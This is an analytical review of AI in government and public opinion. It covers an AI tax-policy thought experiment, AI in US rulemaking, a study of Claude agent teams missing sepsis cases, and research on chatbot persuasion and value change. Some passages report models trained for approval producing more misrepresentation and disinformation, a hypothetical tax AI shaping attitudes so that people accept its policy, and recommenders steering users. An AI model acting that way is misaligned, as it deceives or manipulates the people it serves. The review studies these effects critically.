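Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, examine a case in which the AI works as intended. They imagine a country that has agreed to reduce economic inequality and lets an AI system adjust its taxes to do so. Policymakers first choose a goal function, the number the system tries to improve, based on measures of income and wealth inequality. They then choose which levers it may adjust, such as tax rates, exemptions and credits, and which data it may use. The data would have to include detailed records of how individuals and groups respond to tax changes. Through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, the system tries different taxes on the population, observes the effects and keeps revising the policy.

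Democracy benefits because somebody has to write the goal down. One measure that Mökander and Schroeder mention is the Palma ratio, which divides the income of the richest tenth of the population by that of the poorest four-tenths. Suppose that, of ten households, the richest earns €200,000 and the poorest four earn €20,000 each. The ratio is 2.5. Moving €12,000 from the richest household to the poorest four would reduce it to 2.04. Taking €40,000 from the richest and wasting it would reduce it to 2.0, so a system designed to minimise the ratio would choose the second policy, even though nobody gains.

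If the government publishes the formula, critics can point this out and demand a constraint. Mökander and Schroeder propose one based on John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off members of society as well off as possible. Everyone can debate whether that is the right aim, but few people understand the details of taxation. An ordinary tax code, by contrast, may contain dozens of exemptions that lawmakers added to please their supporters, without stating an aim that anyone could hold them to.

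The public could still be unable to understand how the system pursues its goal. A taxpayer might lose a deduction in March because the system was testing how people in her situation would respond. The tax office could tell her the goal, but it might not be able to explain why this change served it or whether the deduction would return in June. Mökander and Schroeder cite research finding that people are more willing to obey tax laws where the rules are clear and consistently applied, as in Sweden. Constantly adjusting the rules could make people less willing to comply.

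They also object that the system would treat people as experimental subjects and favour equality over competing values such as freedom. It might also influence the choice of goal. If it learned to shape people's attitudes so that they accepted higher taxes, the policy would be creating some of its own public support.

A more cautious version would keep much of the benefit. Mökander and Schroeder contrast their scheme with *The AI Economist*, a project that uses similar methods only in simulations. A parliament could publish the goal, compare the policies that perform best in such simulations, and pass one as a fixed law. The law would adapt more slowly, but taxpayers would know the rules in advance and could vote out the people who chose them.

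### AI in US federal rulemaking

American agencies have begun using AI to sort public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an excerpt from a Bloomberg report, says that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment.

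Agencies most need facts or arguments they had missed from public comments, but sentiment is easy to count. A tool that labels a detailed engineering objection "opposes" records the least useful information in it. The label does little harm and may save time if staff also read the objection, but if they read only a summary of the labels, the agency has replaced the purpose of the consultation with a goal it can measure.

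Agencies also use AI to write regulations, according to an abstract by the legal scholar Bridget Dooling in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). The law requires agencies to use reasoned decision-making, and former officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn actions associated with AI, because it is generally impossible to understand how most current systems reach their conclusions. This opacity is a problem if an agency relies on the system's conclusion, but much less of one if officials check a draft and can defend every step themselves.

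In practice, a challenger may never reach that question. Dooling points out that agencies don't say which rules they used AI for and that readers can't reliably detect it. A person who wants to sue over improper use therefore doesn't know which rules to challenge. An agency that says nothing may face little legal risk, which gives it little incentive to disclose its use of AI.

#### Better decisions or better justifications?

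Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins, argues that AI could improve how government agencies perceive, reason, decide and remember, and could make their work easier for outsiders to examine. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel disagrees, arguing that officials' incentives limit government more than a lack of information does. If the real decision is made elsewhere and the published analysis only defends it, better tools will make the defence more impressive without changing the decision. Broughel also worries that once anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment, agencies may discount all comments, and real experts will have less reason to write.

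In a note published with the essay, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to oversee agencies directly.

Broughel probably overstates how much of the process is a formality. He cites a GAO survey of 52 programme offices, almost all of which said that comments had led to at least some substantive change in final rules. Agencies may overstate their responsiveness in such a survey, but the DOCKET study's finding that some final rules reuse commenters' wording also suggests that comments affect rules. Caputo's remedy is limited to the written record. An outside group with a good model could find every ignored comment and contradiction in a public file, but it could not detect unrecorded conversations.

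Agencies predict the costs and benefits of many rules, so researchers could partly test this disagreement by comparing those predictions with what happened, for rules written before and after an agency adopted AI. If the analyses became longer and more polished but their predictions were no more accurate, that would support Broughel. More accurate predictions would support Caputo, though officials might still be choosing the same policies for the same political reasons.

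### Agents that leave safety to each other

An office may go further and give a whole task to a team of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that behave well alone still do so in teams. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and even treating only 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost $1,445 on average. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

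Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with the other two models. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An office that tests one agent before buying a team of them may therefore learn little about how the team will behave.

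The likely cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely than single agents to test the finished system on real data, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the analysis adjusted for these three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

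Teams did not reliably improve when programmers reviewed each other's work, or when the manager or dedicated reviewers did so, even with instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap, though a group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one programmer safety lead, with the power to change any file. With both measures, teams matched single agents in the sepsis task and came within a few points of them in the news task, except for Opus 4.6 teams, which remained 8 points short. Appointing a lead seems to have helped because someone then tested the whole system and fixed it. The document alone did not increase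 testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

In this task, a higher safety score also meant spending more, so it does not always mean a better decision. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard, but a hospital might reasonably choose a different balance between safety and spending. Dividing the work changed that balance without anyone deciding to change it, which is the finding that matters for institutions.

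The results apply most directly to offices that use teams of AI agents, and even there only Claude models have been tested. Human offices resemble the experiment in some ways, and Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea from research on people, including studies of bystanders in emergencies and of the *Challenger* disaster. But human colleagues talk informally, remember past mistakes and may lose their jobs over new ones, whereas the programmers in the experiment could not speak to each other. The experiment suggests that human offices could try giving one named person responsibility for the whole outcome. That person would need the power to change things, as the safety lead had. A compliance officer who can only send memos would be closer to the reviewers, whose work did not reliably help.

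### An audit an outsider could run

An ombudsman or a university team could look for the four effects without examining the inside of a model, provided that the office cooperates or the law gives them access to its files. They would take these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of decisions from before and after the office adopted AI. With 400 from each period, the margin of error around an error rate of 10 per cent would be about 3 points.
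2. Ask the officials who signed the decisions to explain them without the system's help, and compare their reasons with the files. If possible, change a fact that a letter relied on and run the case through the system again.
3. Count how often staff overrule the system.
4. Have two experienced officials decide a share of the cases again, separately and without AI. Have a panel read the cases on which they or the system disagree.
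5. Run the same cases, with the same instructions, through a model from another developer.

The decisions an institution made before it adopted AI provide the baseline Perlman asks about. An office whose error rate fell from 12 to 6 per cent has improved, even if 6 per cent still sounds bad.

We can learn little from how often staff overrule the system unless we know how often it is wrong. Suppose staff overrule 10 of 1,000 recommendations. If only 10 were wrong, staff may have caught every error. If repeating the decisions suggests that 50 were wrong, at least 40 errors got through. Officials' disagreement with the system should also be compared with their disagreement with each other. If two officials differ on 12 per cent of cases and the system differs from each of them on 13 per cent, it disagrees with them about as much as another official would. If it differs from each of them on 25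 per cent, it is probably applying a different standard.

| Result | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can't explain decisions they signed | The office can't properly defend them to the people affected | That the decisions are wrong |
| Changing the stated reason leaves the outcome the same | That reason alone did not decide the case | Which fact did, or whether several were each enough |
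| Staff almost never overrule the system | Checking rarely changes a decision | Whether staff are careless or the system is good |
| The system differs from officials more than they differ from each other | AI has probably changed the standard | Whether the new standard is worse |
| Officials working without AI make more errors each year | Staff are losing skill | That AI is the cause, since the office may have hired less experienced people |
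| Decisions get faster and more appeals succeed | Speed may be crowding out care | That it is, since chatbots may have helped people write better appeals |
| Two developers' models decide differently | The choice of supplier affects people's rights | That either developer intended it |

The two developers' models might share the same defaults, so agreement between them would not prove that officials still set the norms. The auditor would need to check whether the office's own rules cover the disputed point, such as whether a parent may refuse a night shift. If they don't, the office can write a rule.

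In US rulemaking, the audit would fail at the first step. Agencies don't say which rules they used AI to write, so there is no list to sample from. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues include decision records among their recommendations. To be useful here, such a record would have to include the system's name and version, its recommendation, and any changes the official made.

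## Analysing competition for public opinion

An agency that writes its rules with AI still has to answer to the public, and the public forms its opinions while campaigns, companies and media outlets compete to influence them. Deliberation needs at least three things: varied views, claims that other people can check, and some participants who are willing to change position when they hear a better reason. Competition for votes, sales or attention isn't meant to produce these conditions, but it sometimes does, as when a candidate checks a rival's figures for mistakes.

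Persuasion is hard to judge because deliberation needs people who can change their minds. If a chatbot changes someone's view of rail fares, the person may have learned something or may have come to believe something false, and an analyst can't tell which from the size of the change alone. The analyst also has to examine what the person heard.

### Why a false claim can win

A campaign that sticks to the truth has fewer messages to choose from than one that doesn't. If only votes matter, the extra options can only help, as long as nobody exposes the false claims. Suppose a false claim gains a candidate 1,000 votes if it goes unexposed and loses 4,000 if somebody exposes it. On average, the claim gains votes whenever the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. A shop that depends on repeat customers has much more to lose from exposure than a seller who will trade under another name next month.

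AI can change this calculation in either direction. It gives campaigns more messages to choose from. It may lower the chance that a false claim is exposed if claims multiply faster than anyone can check them, or raise it if rivals and journalists use AI to check. Even a campaign that doesn't intend to lie will probably end up with some false messages if it keeps whichever ones test best without asking why they did well.

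### Moloch's Bargain, step by step

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. (The title alludes to an essay by Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.) Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news events. Each message started from a real product description, biography or news article, and the models had instructions to stay truthful.

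The experiment had four steps:

1. A model wrote two competing messages from the same source text.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini but with different personas, wrote down their thoughts about both messages and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the message that the majority preferred, a method called rejection fine-tuning. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people had thought.
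4. They compared the trained model with the original on new source texts. GPT-4o then examined the messages for harmful content, using a separate set of instructions, or probe, for each kind.

The table gives the percentage of messages that the probes flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Probe | Qwen before | Qwen after | Relative change | Llama before | Llama after | Relative change |
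|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | +39.6% | 2.28 | 2.60 | +14.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | +26.8% | 5.08 | 6.41 | +26.2% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | +11.9% | 23.02 | 24.97 | +8.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | +188.6% | 7.78 | 5.53 | −28.9% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | +16.3% | 0.98 | 1.37 | +39.8% |

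The probe flagged about 48 in every 1,000 of Qwen's social media posts as disinformation, up from 17, a rise of 188.6 per cent. Qwen's populist rhetoric rose by only 11.9 per cent but added slightly more flagged messages per 1,000, because it was already common. Whether populist rhetoric counts as a harm is partly a political judgement. Some of the flagged errors are also small, such as the trained model writing that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

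Llama's social media posts are the main exception. Both training methods reduced the flagged disinformation in them, yet the trained models still won more than half of their contests against the original model, so pleasing this audience didn't always require more falsehood. Even after training, Llama's posts contained more flagged disinformation than Qwen's, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the training.

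Qwen's sales pitches don't fit the idea that less honesty brings more wins either. After training with text feedback, they won 50.5 per cent of contests, which is hardly a gain, yet misrepresentation rose by two-fifths.

The abstract pairs figures from different models or training methods, which makes the trade-off look tidier than it does in the tables. It sets a 6.3 per cent increase in sales beside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. The "increase in sales" is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's share of wins exceeded one half, not a count of sales.

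#### From simulated shoppers to real ones

El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales texts, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained version's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to its result with the simulated audience. Training on simulated shoppers therefore produced text that also appealed more to real people.

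False claims can explain only a little of that preference. If the probe's rate of 2.6 per cent held in this test, about 24 of the 925 trained texts misrepresented the product. Even if all 24 won, half would have won anyway, so false claims would account for only 12 of the roughly 57 wins above an even split. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing.

The experiment leaves out most of the ways sellers and candidates suffer when a falsehood is exposed. A simulated shopper never receives the product, so cannot return it or leave an angry review. Simulated voters don't hear an opponent point out false claims, and they don't remember what the candidate promised last time. All twenty personas also ran on one model, so a quirk in that model's preferences could affect all of them at once. The result is good evidence that training for approval can increase falsehood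 without anyone asking for it, but much weaker evidence of how far a real market or election would reward the falsehood.

### How far a conversation moves people

Experiments with real people give a better idea of what persuades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it. Compared with a control group, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's position on average. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people about 50 per cent more than a 200-word message it had written. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the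 initial effect.

Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect. Telling it to argue with facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. The team also had open models write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and send the one a second model predicted would persuade best. This added 2.3 points but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

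An automated checker rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate overall, but the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use facts. The most persuasive combination of settings had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. With those settings, models made an average of 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. With the average setting, they made between five and six, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. Multiplying these averages suggests that listeners heard about three times as many true claims and seven times as many false ones under the most persuasive settings.

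The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In this setting, competition appears to reward making more claims, with inaccuracy as a by-product. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that a campaign willing to look for its false claims could remove them without losing much persuasiveness.

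#### Against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. Coaching against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

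Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the models were held to human length and speed, their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and they only tied with the coached debaters. A spoken debate, where both sides get the same time, might therefore go differently.

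Most of the effect did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. An effect of almost two points is still surprising so long after a single chat. Repeated conversations might sustain or add to the effect, but nobody has tested this yet.

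#### Votes and signatures

AI models shift firmly held views less than unsettled ones. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises a study by Lin and colleagues in which models argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of this increase remained a month later. The effect exceeded 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where fewer people had a settled view. A referee quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* noted that some participants might have moved only from 100 to 98, which would not change their vote. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three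 countries studied.

A campaign may care less about changing opinions than about getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Arguing with information about the issue was the most effective way to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause.

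The kind of pressure a campaign exerts depends on the proxy it competes for. A campaign that competes for opinions has a reason to supply many claims, whereas one that competes for signatures can do better by rousing its supporters and has less need to inform anyone. An institution that treats a rise in signatures as a change in public opinion could easily misread a signature campaign.

#### What Salvi and colleagues compared

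In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. In some debates, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, education and similar details. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with it were 81.2 per cent higher.

The comparison group was people debating people *without* personal details. The 81.2 per cent therefore combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the details. It is not the gain from personalisation. Nor does it mean that 81 per cent more people changed their minds. If one sets aside the cases in which GPT-4 and a human were equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal details did better 64.4 per cent of the time. (An earlier working paper, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues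 (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, gives 81.7 per cent, based on 820 participants.)

Without the details, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from a human opponent. The 2025 article also reported that GPT-4 with the details significantly outperformed GPT-4 without them, but this rested on a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07 and withdrew the claim that the comparison establishes a benefit from personalisation. There may still be a benefit, since the groups were small enough to miss one. But the much larger British experiments found a benefit of less than half a point, and Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. There is little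 evidence so far that AI can find the perfect argument for each voter.

### Claims that cost more to check than to make

At half an hour per claim, a fact-checker would need more than 18 hours to check the 37 claims in one of those 14-minute conversations. Participants did not have that time, and their instincts helped little. In the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

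PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a website that used AI to publish more articles on more topics. Readers found these articles as persuasive as earlier ones and the site equally credible. This doesn't show how many people the site convinced in total, since the extra articles may go unread. Much synthetic content has no political aim. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) describes material optimised to grab attention or rank high in search. Such material can still make reliable information harder to find.

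However, checkers can test a source's reliability without checking every claim. If 30 per cent of a source's claims are false, someone who checks five at random has an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim, and can then warn others about the source. AI also reduces the work of checking. The automated checker in the 2025 persuasion experiments rated nearly half a million claims, and in a sample its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

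Spot checks work only if the source has a reputation to protect. A newspaper caught in several errors loses readers, while the owner of an anonymous account can open another one. False claims in private conversations are even harder to expose, because rivals can't rebut claims they never see. A candidate's false statement on television reaches the opposing campaign within minutes, but the same statement in 50,000 separate chats may reach nobody who would check it. In the earlier example, using private chats could reduce the chance of exposure to well below 20 per cent. Analysts should therefore ask who besides the recipient can see a message, as well as how many false messages there are.

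### A narrower range of arguments

Public argument could also become poorer without any false claims. Suppose a council plans to cancel a bus route, and 1,000 residents write in. Three of them know that no other route serves a dialysis clinic. If each of the three has an 80 per cent chance of mentioning this when writing unaided, the chance that the council never hears of it is less than 1 per cent. Now suppose the three ask a chatbot for a letter against the cancellation, and it supplies the usual points about traffic, pollution and older passengers. If each then has a 20 per cent chance of adding the clinic, the chance that nobody mentions it is 51 per cent.

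Each letter might be better written than before, so anyone who judged them one by one would see an improvement. The loss is visible only when the letters are read together. The council might also take 900 letters about traffic as 900 separate judgements, even though many of the writers accepted a suggestion from the same model.

There is much less direct evidence for this than for persuasion. The comparison of comments on US regulations found that models rarely made the same claims as human commenters, but those models had no person guiding them. People who tell the chatbot about the clinic will get a letter about the clinic, and someone who would not have written without help adds a view that was missing. To find out whether chatbots narrow or widen the range of arguments overall, an analyst could count the distinct arguments in letters from before and after chatbots became common, using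 samples of equal size because more letters usually contain more arguments. Counting similar phrases would be easier but less useful, because two people can make different points in the same style.

Developers could also narrow public debate on purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can decide which positions their models will and won't argue for. Equal access to the models would not prevent this, because everyone would face the same limits. Refusing to argue for some positions may be sensible, but it affects public debate more when most people draft with models from two or three developers than when they have many to choose from.

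### Why the effects may be smaller than feared

*Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, cites a survey in which 86 per cent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI's role in spreading false information. Earlier research on the media gives reasons to doubt that this concern is warranted. Vargiu and Nai, for example, estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point.

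The fear of filter bubbles is a useful precedent. In the 2010s, many commentators expected personalised feeds to trap people among views like their own. Later research on what people read online generally found that only a minority read such one-sided material, and that search engines and social media often led people to sources they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The larger problem was that many people read hardly any political news. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that this will continue and that lasting changes in opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. It expects AI to have more effect by helping groups with few resources produce content and by letting governments embed their preferred narratives in the models.

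The ten points from a chatbot and the one point from an advertisement come from different settings, so they aren't directly comparable. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested both in one survey experiment with 5,267 people and found no evidence that a chatbot persuaded people better than a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. Part of the apparent advantage of chatbots probably comes from paying people for their attention, which helps advertisements too. The chatbot was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though, and the later results against champion debaters suggest that newer models would do better.

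Reach matters as much as persuasiveness. If 1 per cent of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and each moves 10 points, the average voter moves 0.1 points. An advertisement that moves half of voters by 0.5 points moves the average by 0.25. Chatbots could overtake advertisements if people already talk to them every day for other reasons, so the number of political conversations is at least as important to track as the effect of each one.

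The effects of rival campaigns may also cancel out. If both sides use equally good AI, the election result might hardly change even though thousands of people have changed their minds. That would ease worries about stolen elections, but public deliberation could still suffer, because one side's false claims don't correct the other's. Vote shares are therefore a poor measure of damage to deliberation.

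#### When AI improves the argument

A model can also improve conversations between people who disagree. In a randomised trial, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested changes to their messages before they were sent. The user could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views, though neither side's policy positions changed.

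This is a good result for deliberation, since people listened better and nobody steered them towards a conclusion. It is less attractive to a campaign, which gains no votes from it. A platform that earns money from attention would want to know whether polite conversations keep people online longer than angry ones. Public bodies that fund or organise deliberation have more reason to use such an assistant, and a company might too if users asked for it.

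Persuasive chatbots may also compare well with the alternatives. Another referee in the *Peer Review File* suggested that readers might find the results of Lin and colleagues mildly reassuring, because the models were polite and fairly accurate, unlike much of cable news and social media. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Someone who swaps an hour of angry posts for an hour with one of the more accurate models may well end up better informed.

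Distrust limits harm from persuasion, but also these benefits. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, with instructions not to deceive them. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. A campaign that can't win an argument with an accurate chatbot could therefore try to discredit it.

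### Field evidence from the 2026 midterms

Chatbots were in wide use during the US midterm elections in November 2026. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that about half of American adults used them, and that about 42 per cent of users searched for information with them. The chatbots got some facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who asked AI to research their ballots and even to choose for them. Campaigns also experimented with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

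These reports show that AI was used but not what effect it had, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many votes it changed. They also describe different problems. A campaign that texts voters is optimising for votes. A chatbot that recommends a candidate when asked may have no campaign behind it, and any slant would come from its training. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for early voting can cause somebody to miss their chance to vote without changing their opinion, and an election office can check for such errors by asking each chatbot the same questions every week.

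A campaign could measure its own effect by randomly assigning voters to receive AI conversations, ordinary texts or neither. In the United States, public records show who voted, so researchers could compare turnout without relying on self-reports. If turnout is around 50 per cent, they would need roughly 40,000 voters in each group to have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference. Ballots are secret, so measuring an effect on the choice of candidate would require a survey, ideally one that doesn't mention the texts. The researchers should also count everyone they tried to reach, including people who never replied, because a campaign has to get voters to answer before it can persuade them. Most experiments so far have measured what happens once a conversation is under way.

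## Analysing changes in what people value

A campaign that convinces someone a new railway will run over budget changes a belief, but the person may still care about the same things, such as quiet streets and low taxes. Changes in what people care about are harder to judge, because values change all the time, often for the better. An analyst therefore needs to distinguish harmful changes, such as those produced by brainwashing, from the ordinary changes that come with growing up.

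We can't tell whether a change in someone's values was good just by looking at its result. Suppose an ambitious lawyer has a child and stops caring about promotion. This is a loss by her old values and a gain by her new ones, and there is no neutral set of values to decide between them. The analyst can still ask how the change came about.

### Legitimate value change

In the essay sequence *The Value Change Problem*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that the legitimacy of a change in values depends on the process that produced it. Her main criterion is whether the person took an active part in that process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

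Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects he is missing something, so he listens to jazz and goes to concerts for weeks until he begins to enjoy it. The second joins a cult that venerates jazz, and the cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to instil the same love in him. There is nothing wrong with liking jazz, but only the first person could have changed course. The third picks up the taste from recommended videos. Ammann considers this case mixed because nobody coerced the viewer, but the viewer didn't seek the change, and the platform's main aim was to make money.

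Ammann wants AI systems neither to cause illegitimate changes in what people value nor to prevent legitimate ones. A music service that played only what its listeners already liked could prevent legitimate changes in their taste.

People's endorsement of their new values is useful but weak evidence by itself, since successful indoctrination produces it too. It counts for more when people know how their values changed and have had a real chance to reject the change.

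### When a measure replaces a value

Value capture, as the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines it in *Value Capture* (2024), is a more ordinary process. Someone with rich or still developing values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number. The person adopts that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions. Nguyen describes two people on a European holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they hadn't reached the daily goals on their step counters. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than friendship, but the counters measured only steps.

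A bad proxy ordinarily does harm because it differs from what people want. Value capture removes this difference by changing what people want to match the proxy. For example, a funding agency that cares about good research can notice when its scores no longer help it find any. But if its staff come to care about the scores themselves, they have no reason to object when this happens.

Nguyen doesn't object to measures that people keep under control. Someone can count steps to get fitter, ask after a few months whether they feel better, and throw the counter away if they don't. But consent alone isn't enough to rule out a problem. People buy step counters because they want the motivation, and they may still stop adjusting their aims to their own lives.

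Surveys can miss value capture, because a researcher may sincerely say she values truth yet judge each of her papers by its citations. An analyst should therefore look at choices where the measure and the value conflict. If she never gives up citations to write a better paper, the measure probably determines her choices.

The same measure can change one group's behaviour and another group's values. Nguyen discusses sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of a US magazine's law school rankings. Before the rankings, law schools pursued different missions, and choosing between them made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, schools that kept missions the formula ignored, such as serving poor communities, fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Administrators may have followed the rankings reluctantly, without changing their own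 values, but most applicants seemed to care about the rankings directly. Daily Nous (2026) quotes Nguyen on a similar change in students who arrive loving education and become obsessed with their grades.

### Education, advertising and good advice

Education fails a strict version of Ammann's test. Six-year-olds don't choose to go to school, they can't leave, and they come out with many of the values their teachers intended. But without any education, children would be less able to examine values. A fairer test is whether a school leaves its pupils more or less able to question what it taught them. A school that has pupils compare conflicting accounts of a war does better than one that punishes questions, even if both teach patriotism. On Nguyen's account, too, people can take the seed of a value from their family or school, provided they go on to adapt it.

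Most advertising is legitimate, because it changes beliefs or choices of brand and people can ignore it. It is harder to defend when it exploits an insecurity that viewers don't recognise in themselves. The size of the effect is a poor guide to legitimacy, because a documentary that leads someone to change careers may affect them far more than any advertisement and still be legitimate.

An assistant that gives good advice is harder to judge. Suppose a man consults one for a year about what to cook, whom to call and whether to take a job, and the advice makes him happier. If he can explain why he took the job and sometimes turns suggestions down, he has had a good adviser. If he can't explain his choice and no longer considers alternatives, he would find it hard to correct a mistake, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

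People may also want a change that they can't stop halfway. Someone with a drinking problem might agree to a month in a clinic with no right to leave early, knowing that they will want to leave. A process can therefore be legitimate even if the person can't always leave, as long as they freely gave up that right beforehand.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The platform that recommended the jazz videos predicts how long each person would watch each video and shows the ones with the longest predicted times. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, explain that such a platform can improve its results either by learning more about what its users do or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. The steering need not be deliberate. If a company tests several versions of its recommender on live users and keeps the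 one that performs best, it will also keep any gains that came from changing the users.

Predictions affect behaviour elsewhere too. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an election forecast that changes turnout and therefore the result.

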